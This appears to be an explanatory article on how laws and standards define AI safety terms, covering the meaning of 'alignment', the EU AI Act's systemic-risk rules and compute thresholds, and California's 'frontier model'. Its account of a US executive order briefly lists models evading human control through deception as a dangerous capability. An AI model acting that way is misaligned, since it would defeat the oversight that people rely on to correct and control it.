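# Legal and standards definitions of AI safety terms, and whether they change what the terms mean

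## What does a legal definition do that a dictionary definition does not?

A legal definition sets what a word means within a particular law or a document that supports one. In recent years legislators have defined much of the vocabulary of AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act defines "general-purpose AI model" and "systemic risk", and American state laws define "frontier model" and "catastrophic risk". A company that develops a large model has to work out whether these terms apply to it, because its legal duties depend on the answer. The legal definitions apply even if researchers or dictionaries use the words differently.

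Researchers were using many of these terms, often in several senses, before any legislature defined them. Some have tried to settle the meanings by argument. Legislation is a very different way to fix a meaning, and it is not obvious how far either method works.

### Reporting a meaning, laying one down, sharpening one

Different kinds of definition are open to different objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls a definition descriptive when it aims to fit the way people already use a word, so a mismatch with usage counts against it. The same is true of dictionary definitions. In AI, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives "a common definition" of alignment as the process of making an AI's goals, values and behaviours consistent with what its creators or operators intend. That statement would be false if researchers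 did not commonly use the word that way. It adds that scientists do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have, so much current research works with a narrower sense, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Even someone reporting usage carefully therefore has to choose between how people define the word and what they do in their experiments.

A stipulative definition gives a word a meaning whether or not anyone has used it that way before. The Encyclopedia's example is an invented word, "raimex", for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Given that definition, no observation could show that a raimex isn't rational. The AI Act also stipulates a meaning for "systemic risk", a phrase financial regulators had long used for failures that spread from bank to bank. The Act ties the phrase to the most capable general-purpose AI models instead. This difference can confuse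 readers, but it isn't an error in the Act.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a method between reporting and stipulating, called explication, which respects the central uses of a term and stipulates the rest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with the redefinition of "planet", which excluded Pluto, kept the other eight planets and made the word much clearer. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) attempts something similar, proposing that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The paper also says that any such definition should explain why the recognised research programmes belong together and should help to reduce harm. The first test keeps the definition close to existing usage, since one that strayed too far would define a different concept,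 while the second allows some departures. Under the proposed definition, work on bias, privacy and misinformation fully counts as AI safety research, although many people in the field treat it as marginal.

Legal and dictionary definitions can overlap. The AI Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Safety engineers would recognise this definition, but it would apply in the Act even if they didn't.

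### How drafters build a statutory definition

Department of Justice Canada's *Definitions*, a guide for the lawyers who draft federal legislation, says that definitions in legislative texts "are stipulative", so it advises drafters to define a word only where they depart from its commonly understood meaning. Capitol Weekly reports that judges in California expect a definition when the legislature is not using the dictionary sense. EU drafters are less sparing with definitions. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces that article of the AI Act, lists 68 definitions, including one for "instructions for use".

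The list of definitions in Article 3 opens with the scope clause "For the purposes of this Regulation". "Provider" therefore has the Article 3 meaning inside the Regulation, but the clause does not affect what the word means in a newspaper or a conference paper. Some legal systems apply definitions more widely. Under Canada's Interpretation Act, a definition also applies to other enactments on the same subject unless a contrary intention appears, though this rule still governs only how laws are read.

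The effect of a legal definition also depends on its verb. "Includes" normally keeps the ordinary meaning and adds to it, as in the *Commonwealth Legislative Drafting Manual*'s example of a "theatre" that includes a cinema. "Means" replaces the ordinary meaning with an exhaustive definition. In another of the manual's examples, "oil" means crude petroleum in an unrefined state, so refined petroleum is not oil under that law. California drafters should never write "means and includes", according to Capitol Weekly; the Canadian guide allows "means … and includes" for doubtful cases, with a warning.

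The choice between "means" and "includes" matters most when something new turns up. A court can still ask whether people would ordinarily use the term for the new thing if the definition says "includes", but it has to work from the words of the definition if it says "means". All 68 definitions in Article 3 use "means", which makes them exhaustive but not necessarily precise. For instance, a general-purpose AI model must display "significant generality", and somebody still has to decide how much generality is significant.

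Many of the words in a legal definition have definitions of their own, so a reader has to substitute one into another. Under the Act, a provider of a model is, roughly, a person or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and "places it on the market" under its own name or trademark. Placing on the market means the first "making available on the market". Making available means supplying the model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. A company that gives its model away in the EU as part of its business is therefore a provider, though a reader relying on the everyday sense of "market" might conclude that it isn't.

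Some of these chains lead to other EU regulations, which Article 3 cites for the definitions of "personal data" and "harmonised standard". Others end in an undefined term. Article 3 defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model", so the definitions that rely on that term, including the one for "systemic risk", still depend partly on ordinary usage.

None of this yet tells anyone to do anything. The Canadian guide instructs drafters to keep rules of conduct out of definitions, and in the AI Act the duties likewise stand in other articles, which use the defined words. A "serious incident", for example, is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

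- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 3 defines serious incidents, and although the duty to report them is elsewhere in the Act, the definition determines much of what that duty requires. If a system attempts something dangerous but fails, causing none of the four results, there has been no serious incident under the definition, even if every safety researcher would call it serious. The Canadian guide says that when a word denotes something fundamental to a law, its definition is equivalent to a provision on what the law applies to, and drafters should consider moving it to the front. Ignoring a dictionary definition risks only misunderstanding, but a provider who ignores Article 3 risks a fine.

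Good drafters limit their use of this power. Canada's Criminal Code defines "cattle" to include horses, mules, pigs, sheep and goats. The definition is legally valid, but the guide advises against imitating it because readers must remember that a familiar word has an unfamiliar sense, which makes the law harder to read and understand. This advice is based on drafters' experience, not measurement, but it suggests that readers can be legally required to apply a definition and still have the ordinary meaning in mind.

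### Which documents bind

The documents that define AI terms differ widely in legal force. A statute is a law enacted by a legislature, and it binds everyone within its scope. The AI Act, as an EU regulation, applies directly in every member state. A Commission guideline is the European Commission's published view of how to read the law. It doesn't bind companies or courts, but the Commission is likely to challenge a company that departs from it. A code of practice is a set of commitments that companies may sign to show how they meet their legal duties, which apply whether or not they sign. A voluntary standard is a technical specification published by a standards body, and it has legal force only if a law or contract gives it some.

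So only the statute binds by itself, but the other documents still do much to define its terms. The first entry in Article 3 defines "AI system" in a single sentence, and the Commission found that this definition needed its own guideline. The law firm DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists that guideline, from February 2025, along with a July 2025 guideline on the scope of the obligations for providers of general-purpose models and a code of practice for such models from the same month.

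### The implementation problem

Philosophers call the deliberate assessment and revision of concepts or word meanings conceptual engineering. Its best-known difficulty is the implementation problem, which is how to get other people to use a word with the meaning one has decided it ought to have. The main statement of the problem is Herman Cappelen's book *Fixing Language* (2018). In *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*, a reply to critics, Cappelen divides the work into assessing the words and concepts we have, developing proposals to improve them, and putting the proposals into effect. He argues that reformers lack control over the last part, though his argument doesn't rule out control over the first two.

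Cappelen argues from externalism, the view that meaning depends on facts outside any one speaker's head. Some of these facts are historical, such as how a word was first applied and how it passed from speaker to speaker. Nobody can change that history or know much of it. Others are patterns of use, which for an English word consist of billions of speech events that no one directs. Even someone who knew all these facts would not know how they determine the word's meaning. The philosophers Laura Schroeter and François Schroeter objected that our lack of control over meaning does not follow only from our ignorance of what fixes it. Cappelen agrees that it does not follow logically, but relies on the other assumptions above to make the conclusion hard to reject.

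They also complained that his picture leaves reformers flailing. He answers that he can't control how much his students get out of his lectures either, and that it would be inaccurate to describe him as flailing. He even sees an advantage in this lack of control, because if a language were easy to change, its speakers' conflicting wishes would soon wreck it. Cogburn (2019), in a review of *Fixing Language*, says one of the book's chief virtues is that it does not make improvement look unrealistically easy.

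Not every philosopher accepts externalism, and the argument is strongest for words like "family" that everyone uses. A technical term in a young field has a short, well-documented history and perhaps thousands of regular users, many of whom read each other's papers. The record of "alignment" is not encouraging, though one might expect deliberate revision to work for such a term if it works for any.

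*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) traces the phrase "AI alignment" to research from around 2016 on how to keep future, highly capable systems from taking control away from humans. Other academics and companies then adopted the phrase. By 2022 OpenAI researchers were describing language models as "not aligned with their users" because the models gave untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers. Other researchers apply the word to the effects of AI on society, so a recommender system can do exactly what its designers want and still be misaligned because it feeds addiction or polarisation. Jha and colleagues argue that these senses conflict in practice. Training a model to make fewer things up is progress for someone who wants reliable answers, but may be a step backwards for someone worried about a takeover, because it makes the system more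 competent without making its aims any safer.

People in the field noticed the drift and tried to deal with it. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, the researcher Paul Christiano began to define alignment and almost at once narrowed it to "intent alignment", the property that an AI is trying to do what you want it to do. Speakers add a qualifier like that when they cannot count on the word alone being understood. It helps their own listeners but doesn't change how everyone else uses the word. Five years later, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) still had to distinguish between two senses of "misalignment", departure from a specified target and harmful results.

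The meaning of "safety" has also shifted, without anyone deciding that it should. *Alignment and safety part one* recalls a researcher who claimed to "just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and remarks that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite. This is one anecdote, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer an explanation of why definitions have so little effect on how people use the word. They distinguish the concept people think they are applying from the concept that actually guides their use of a word. They think many safety researchers would agree with a broad definition of their field if shown one, but would still treat research on bias as somebody else's subject. If that is right, winning the argument about a definition is only a small part of changing usage. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore recommend, but cannot require, shared conferences, wider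 remits for funders, and an end to separate "ethics" and "safety" teams at AI companies.

A legislature can enforce a meaning within its territory for the words it chooses to define. The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" and attaches duties to it, but Article 3 has no entry for "alignment". Jha and colleagues point out that the Act refers to "alignment with human intent" without distinguishing the competing senses. Queloz and Bieber (2022), in *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, argue that a society can control how much power anyone has over conceptual change. They hold that in some domains the practical pressure to share one technical vocabulary is strong enough to require institutions that can enforce it, although there are liberal and democratic reasons to keep such changes hard to impose by default.

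AI regulation looks like a domain of that kind, so two questions remain. Does legal force lead the companies and officials it binds to keep using a term as the law defines it? And do researchers, whom the law mostly does not bind, adopt that definition in their own work?

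## How does the EU AI Act decide which models carry "systemic risk"?

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. To find out whether its model belongs to this class, a provider works through three definitions in Article 3, a classification rule in Article 51 and a procedure in Article 52. In practice, it will probably first check whether training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of computer arithmetic such as one multiplication. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold is capable enough to belong to the class.

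### The chain of definitions

The classification starts with the definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63). Under the Act as adopted in 2024, such a model "displays significant generality", can do many different tasks competently, and can become part of many other systems, however the provider releases it. The definition mentions self-supervised training, in which the data supply their own answers (the next word of a text, for instance) so people don't have to label them, but it does not require this method. It excludes models still in research, development or prototyping before release, which causes some difficulty over models that companies use only internally.

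Point 64 defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that equal or surpass those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The Act doesn't specify which capabilities to compare or how many models count as the most advanced. On a strict reading, only the leading model and any that equaled it would qualify.

Point 65 defines "systemic risk" itself, and it has several parts:

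- The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", that is, through the businesses that build on the model.

The words "specific to" narrow the definition considerably, because it is hard to call a risk specific to high-impact capabilities if a small, old model could cause the same harm just as easily, however serious the harm. The definition does not list dangers, though the EU's Code of Practice later named four.

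Under the Act's combined definitions, a systemic risk is roughly a large-scale risk that comes with the abilities of the best models of the day. The risks covered by the term therefore change whenever the best models improve, even if nobody amends the Act.

### Two routes into the class

The European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out two ways a general-purpose model can be classified as carrying systemic risk. Under paragraph 1(a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools and benchmarks. Under paragraph 1(b), it qualifies if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in 1(a). The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

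The 10^25 figure in paragraph 2 creates a presumption under paragraph 1(a). The law treats a presumption as true until someone shows otherwise, so crossing the threshold does not prove what a model can do. The Commission is supposed to specify the tools and benchmarks in delegated acts, which are supplementary rules it makes under powers the statute gives it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat those acts as still to come. That leaves training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, as the only general test with a numerical threshold.

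One result is that a provider can have these duties for a model below the compute threshold without having to tell anyone. Suppose a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP matches the best models on every benchmark. It has high-impact capabilities by definition, so paragraph 1(a) covers it and the duties apply. But on the Commission's reading, a provider must notify only if a model passes the threshold or if the provider makes a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities.

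Lawyers can also disagree about what puts a model in the class. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that Article 3(65) defines systemic risk separately from the conditions in Article 51, and argues that a model must meet that definition as well as have high-impact capabilities. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as classified from the moment it meets either condition in Article 51(1), and leave it to the provider to show that the risk is absent. On both readings, a capable model without systemic risk should end up outside the class, but they differ over who has to prove whether the risk is present, which matters a great deal when there is little evidence.

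When the Commission designates a model under paragraph 1(b), it has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a compliance company's copy of the text, first lists the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the quality or size of the data set, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output. Compute can be indicated by the estimated cost, time or energy of training. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also mentions the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models used in AI agents.

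Annex XIII sets no minimum score, so designation is a matter of overall judgement. It can cover models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes ESM3, a protein model trained with 10^24 FLOP, as a candidate. Designation might also cover models that are widely used but not advanced. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, has proposed a way to measure a model's "reach" for this purpose. It is concerned with risks such as bias, which become serious when many people use a model, even one behind the technological frontier. Designating models for their reach fits the word "impact" in Article 51(1)(b), but fits poorly with point 65, which requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities.

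### Notification and rebuttal

A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition in Article 51(1)(a), or of learning that its model will meet it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Providers often know in advance that a model will meet the condition, because they plan large training runs and reserve the computers well ahead. The guidelines therefore expect them to estimate the total compute before the main run begins, so a provider may have to report a model that does not exist yet. If the estimate falls below the threshold, the provider has to keep tracking the total throughout the model's life. In the notification, the provider states the compute to two significant figures and explains how it estimated the amount.

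With its notification, a provider can submit arguments that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The European Commission distinguishes two kinds of argument, one of which is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities despite its training compute. A provider arguing this should supply actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, data and expected tool use. The Commission will also consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question.

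A provider may instead accept that its model is highly capable but argue that it is still not risky. The Commission does not count filters or other mitigations, existing or planned, in the model's favour at this stage, because in its view the model still poses the risks that those measures address. Mitigations count later, towards the provider's duty to reduce risk. "With systemic risk" therefore describes a model without its provider's precautions, and even a very well protected model can carry the label permanently. A newspaper reader would probably take the phrase to mean that the product was dangerous as sold.

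The duties continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, who must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission rejects them, the model stays in the class. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

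### A relative definition and a fixed number

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, but the threshold of 10^25 FLOP stays fixed until someone changes it. The two matched reasonably well in 2023, when GPT-4 was among the leading models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that GPT-4's training used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It estimates 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, or about 22 times as much. A new model trained today with as much compute as GPT-4 would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, though it might be far behind the most advanced models.

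The European Commission says that "high-impact capabilities" does not refer to a fixed level, and that it will judge whether a model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. A provider whose model meets the compute threshold can argue in rebuttal that the model does not meet this definition, but it must make the case for each model at its own expense.

The Act gives less guidance on a model that was among the best when its provider notified the Commission but has since fallen behind. Under Article 52(5), a provider with new reasons can request reassessment from six months after designation. This provision covers models the Commission designated under Annex XIII, but doesn't mention models that entered the class through the presumption.

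### What the guidelines add

The Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold applies only to general-purpose models, so a model must first qualify as one. The Commission considered it impossible to list the capabilities that make a model general, so its guidelines offer an indicative criterion instead. The model must be trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and be able to generate language, as text (including computer code) or speech, or to produce images or video from text. The Commission chose these outputs because a model that handles language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, while image and video generators are flexible enough to serve many tasks.

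The 10^23 threshold is based on another recital, which says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Commission estimated the compute of eight unnamed models of roughly that size and got figures from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. The threshold matches the recital only loosely. A model with 600 million parameters exceeds the threshold because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold, although the recital seems to include it.

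The consultation draft of April 2025 set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP. The final guidelines raised it to 10^23, although the statutory phrase, "significant generality", did not change. According to a footnote in the guidelines, the earlier reference examples included several models trained with less than 10^23 FLOP, but academic groups and research non-profits had built them purely for research. The European Commission decided that these models did not represent the ones the Act should cover.

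The criterion can be wrong in either direction, and the guidelines allow for that. Most of their examples are narrow models trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the line:

- A model that only transcribes speech meets the criterion, since it produces text, but it is not a general-purpose model because it can do only one narrow kind of task.
- The same goes for a music generator that sings the lyrics it receives.
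- A chess program or a weather model fails the criterion at the outset, because it generates neither language nor images or video from text.

Conversely, a model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose if it is general. The threshold is therefore enough to classify ordinary models, but anyone with an unusual model has to check it against the wording of point 63.

Under the guidelines, the Commission also treats a model as the same model if its provider keeps developing it after the main training run. If another company modifies the model, that company becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't be expected to know the original figure and can't estimate it, the test instead uses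 a third of the 10^25 threshold for a model with systemic risk, or a third of the 10^23 threshold for any other general-purpose model.

### Working out the numbers

For many large language models, the European Commission accepts the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is a rough count of the arithmetic per parameter for each token: about two operations when the model makes a prediction and four when the training procedure works out how to correct it.

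A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If it generates text, it meets the criterion for a general-purpose model, but its compute is about one-fourteenth of the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A model with 400 billion parameters and the same data uses 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 3.6 times the threshold. Epoch AI estimates a similar figure, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. With 15 trillion tokens, a model would cross the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

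| | 8 billion parameters | 400 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Above 10^23? | Yes | Yes |
| Above 10^25? | No | Yes |
| Modifier becomes a provider above (original compute known) | 2.4 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Modifier becomes a provider above (original compute unknown) | 3.3 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

Now suppose another company continues training the larger model. If it knows the original compute, it becomes a provider once it has used more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 5 trillion further tokens by the same formula, a third of the original data. If it neither knows the original compute nor can estimate it, the limit drops to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1.4 trillion tokens, which in effect assumes that the original model only just reached the threshold. A modification that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP therefore makes the company a provider in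 the second case but not in the first. This gives companies that modify models a reason to want developers to publish their compute.

A modifier who exceeds the limit has to notify the Commission, which will presume that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too. The Commission says that few modifications may currently meet the test, and describes it as mainly a provision for the future.

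Providers who know their hardware use more precisely than their token counts can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of processors, the running time, each processor's peak speed and the fraction of that speed achieved (utilisation). In one of the Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 processor-hours to train. With a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations a second per processor and 50% utilisation, that gives about 10^23 FLOP.

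With either method, a provider must decide what to count as "training compute", a term the guidelines use in two senses. For a model without systemic risk, it covers only computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters. To test a model against the 10^25 threshold, a provider has to include much more, such as the computation used to generate private synthetic training data. If it generates 100 samples and keeps ten, the computation for all 100 counts. The provider doesn't count safety tests, failed experiments or the training of a larger "parent" model from which it distils a smaller one. The estimate may be wrong by up to 30%, so a provider could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that used slightly more than 10^25.

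### Is training compute a good stand-in for risk?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, criticised compute thresholds in 2024. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports two of her objections: training compute is a doubtful proxy for risk, and any threshold may quickly become obsolete.

Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a crude proxy for capabilities and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm. Some high-compute models may be of little concern, and some low-compute models may be dangerous. But they argue that a regulator needs a test it can apply early and cheaply. A company can estimate compute before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. Cheating is difficult because a developer who cuts compute generally gets a weaker model. Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold spares small developers. Risk estimates and capability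 tests would be better proxies, but they are harder to obtain and mostly unavailable before a model exists. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute used as an initial filter, with closer examination to decide which precautions a model needs. They say Hooker's criticism misdescribes existing regulations, which mostly use it this way. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also approves of the EU's use of compute to pick out models for scrutiny, but warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on it.

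This answers the complaint about proxies well if the threshold is used only as a filter, as it mostly is in the AI Act. A provider that crosses 10^25 must assess and reduce risks, but the measures it must take don't depend on the number, and it can try to rebut the classification. The answer works less well for the one-third rule. Heim and Koessler cite evidence that improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's capabilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Yet fine-tuning, one of the main ways to make such improvements, usually takes about 1% of the original compute. The largest case they knew of, apart from an unusual robotics model, took about 14%. A modifier could therefore make a model much more capable while using far less than a third of the original compute.

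Hooker's worry about obsolescence has held up better. By Heim and Koessler's figures, the compute used in training has grown about fourfold a year, so it outgrows a fixed threshold by a factor of 16 in two years. They agree that regulators should update thresholds, but the right direction isn't obvious. Better algorithms produce the same capabilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. There are also reasons to raise it, since cheaper computing brings smaller companies over it and experience may show that models just above it are fairly harmless.

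Reasoning models have added a difficulty that was less visible in early 2024. They work through a problem at length before answering, and they perform better when they use more computation while running, known as inference compute. The AI Act's threshold does not count the inference compute that users consume after release. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that a developer could therefore use more inference compute to bring a model trained below a threshold up to the level of models above it. Ord notes that many techniques for using more inference compute stop helping after a point, but also that OpenAI had demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. In an illustration from *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in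 one pass might need only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons at greater length.

Counting inference compute as well would be difficult. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that researchers understand much less about how capabilities grow with inference than with training, and that the gains vary with the task and the model. Several organisations may run the same agent without knowing of each other, so none of them could report the total. If an agent keeps learning as it works, inference is also hard to separate from training. Ord suggests a simpler fix, which is to lower the threshold to perhaps 10^24 for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy inference. The AI Act has no such rule, but the Commission could still designate such a model under Annex XIII, whose criteria include autonomy and tool use. *Beyond Training* concludes that training compute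 remains a useful pre-screen but can't be used to govern what happens to a model afterwards. This is close to Heim and Koessler's position, and it relies more on designation than the Act's drafters may have expected.

### Models above the line

Few companies publish their training compute, so outsiders must estimate how many models exceed 10^25. Epoch AI lists 33, and another 22 that it considers probably below the threshold but cannot rule out. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the true number is now certainly higher. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. It inferred several others from benchmark scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and it does not count separate versions of the same model. Even so, 33 is a lot of models to call the most advanced. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26, ten times the EU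 threshold, by the start of 2027.

The Act's drafters expected the threshold to need changing. Recital 111, reproduced in *Chapter V* by the law firm Hannes Snellman, describes an "initial threshold" to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve. Article 51(3) directs the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" by delegated act, which doesn't require new legislation. The journalist Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, and that tens more models were expected to cross it within months.

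Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and amended the AI Act without changing how it classifies models as carrying systemic risk. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, the regulation postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the Act, and added two prohibited practices. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, says it neither suspended nor deferred the duties on general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, traces the amendment to problems such as missing technical standards and slow progress on national governance, neither of which requires new definitions of general-purpose models or systemic risk. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July marks no changes to Articles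 51 and 52 and keeps the threshold at 10^25.

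## How do American laws define a "frontier model"?

American laws also classify AI models by training compute, but their threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. California includes this threshold in its definition of "frontier model", so a broadly trained model that exceeds it is a frontier model however badly it performs, whereas a provider in the EU can argue that a model above the EU threshold is too weak to belong to the EU's corresponding class. The 10^26 figure entered American policy through an executive order that is no longer in force.

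### The "dual-use foundation model"

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and a later president can cancel it without asking Congress. The official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), introduced the term "dual-use foundation model". People usually call a technology dual-use if it has both civilian and military applications. Under the order, a model had to meet these conditions:

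- Its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision.
- It had at least tens of billions of parameters.
- It was applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performed very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses. The European Commission similarly ignores mitigations when it classifies a model.

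The last condition is hard to apply, because somebody has to judge how dangerous a model is, or could easily become. The order used a simpler test for its reporting duty, which relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies tell the government about their training runs, security measures and safety test results. The Secretary of Commerce was to decide which models this covered. Until then, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The 10^26 figure was therefore a temporary threshold for reporting, and the definition of a dual-use foundation model did not mention it. The threshold was also high for its time, at nearly five times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4.

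President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, a copy of part of the federal code, cites section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148 for the revocation. Another order later that month (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order.

The definition of "dual-use foundation model" applied only for the purposes of the order, so it lost its legal effect when the order did. No company now has a duty under the order that depends on the definition. Researchers can still use the phrase, and anyone reading the documents that agencies wrote under the order still needs to know what it meant.

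The order's threshold of 10^26 operations outlasted its term "dual-use". A Senate bill from the order's final weeks, AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), used the threshold to define a "covered frontier artificial intelligence model". The state laws that followed reuse the order's wording, "integer or floating-point operations", and their definitions of "catastrophic risk" include close variants of its three dangerous tasks. But state legislators dropped "dual-use" and made the compute threshold, a stopgap in the order, part of the definition itself. They could do this because the revocation cancelled a federal instruction and did not affect what states could copy from it.

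### California's chain of definitions

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as a pared-down successor to SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed the year before. It took effect in January 2026, and of the three states' definitions, only California's already apply.

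Like the AI Act, SB 53 defines its main term using other defined terms. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, starts by defining "artificial intelligence model" as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The AI Act uses a similar definition for a different term, "AI system".

California defines a "foundation model" as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed "for generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The EU's definition depends on whether a model displays significant generality, while California's depends partly on what the developer designed the model to do. Neither law specifies how broad or general a model has to be. In California this vagueness rarely matters, because few companies would use 10^26 operations to train a narrow model.

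A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The EU threshold doesn't mention integer operations, which are arithmetic on whole numbers. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modifications by the developer, so a model can start below the threshold and cross it later.

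SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's rebuttal or designation procedures, so a developer can't escape the definition by showing that its model is mediocre, and the state can't add a dangerous model that used less compute. The legislature acknowledged the second gap in its findings, writing that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that California may then need more legislation. The act's whistleblower protections already cover warnings about catastrophic risk from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below the compute threshold.

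A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The definition also covers someone who "intends to use" enough compute. Without those words, a company halfway through a large run might argue that it was not yet a frontier developer, because a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations and no such model existed yet.

The same definition affects companies that modify other people's models. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and continues the training with another 5 × 10^25. The total is well above the 10^26 threshold, but SB 53 counts the compute "the person has used". This company has used only half the threshold amount, so on the most natural reading it is not a frontier developer. Under the European Commission's one-third test, the limit would be 4 × 10^25, and the company would become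 a provider with duties of its own.

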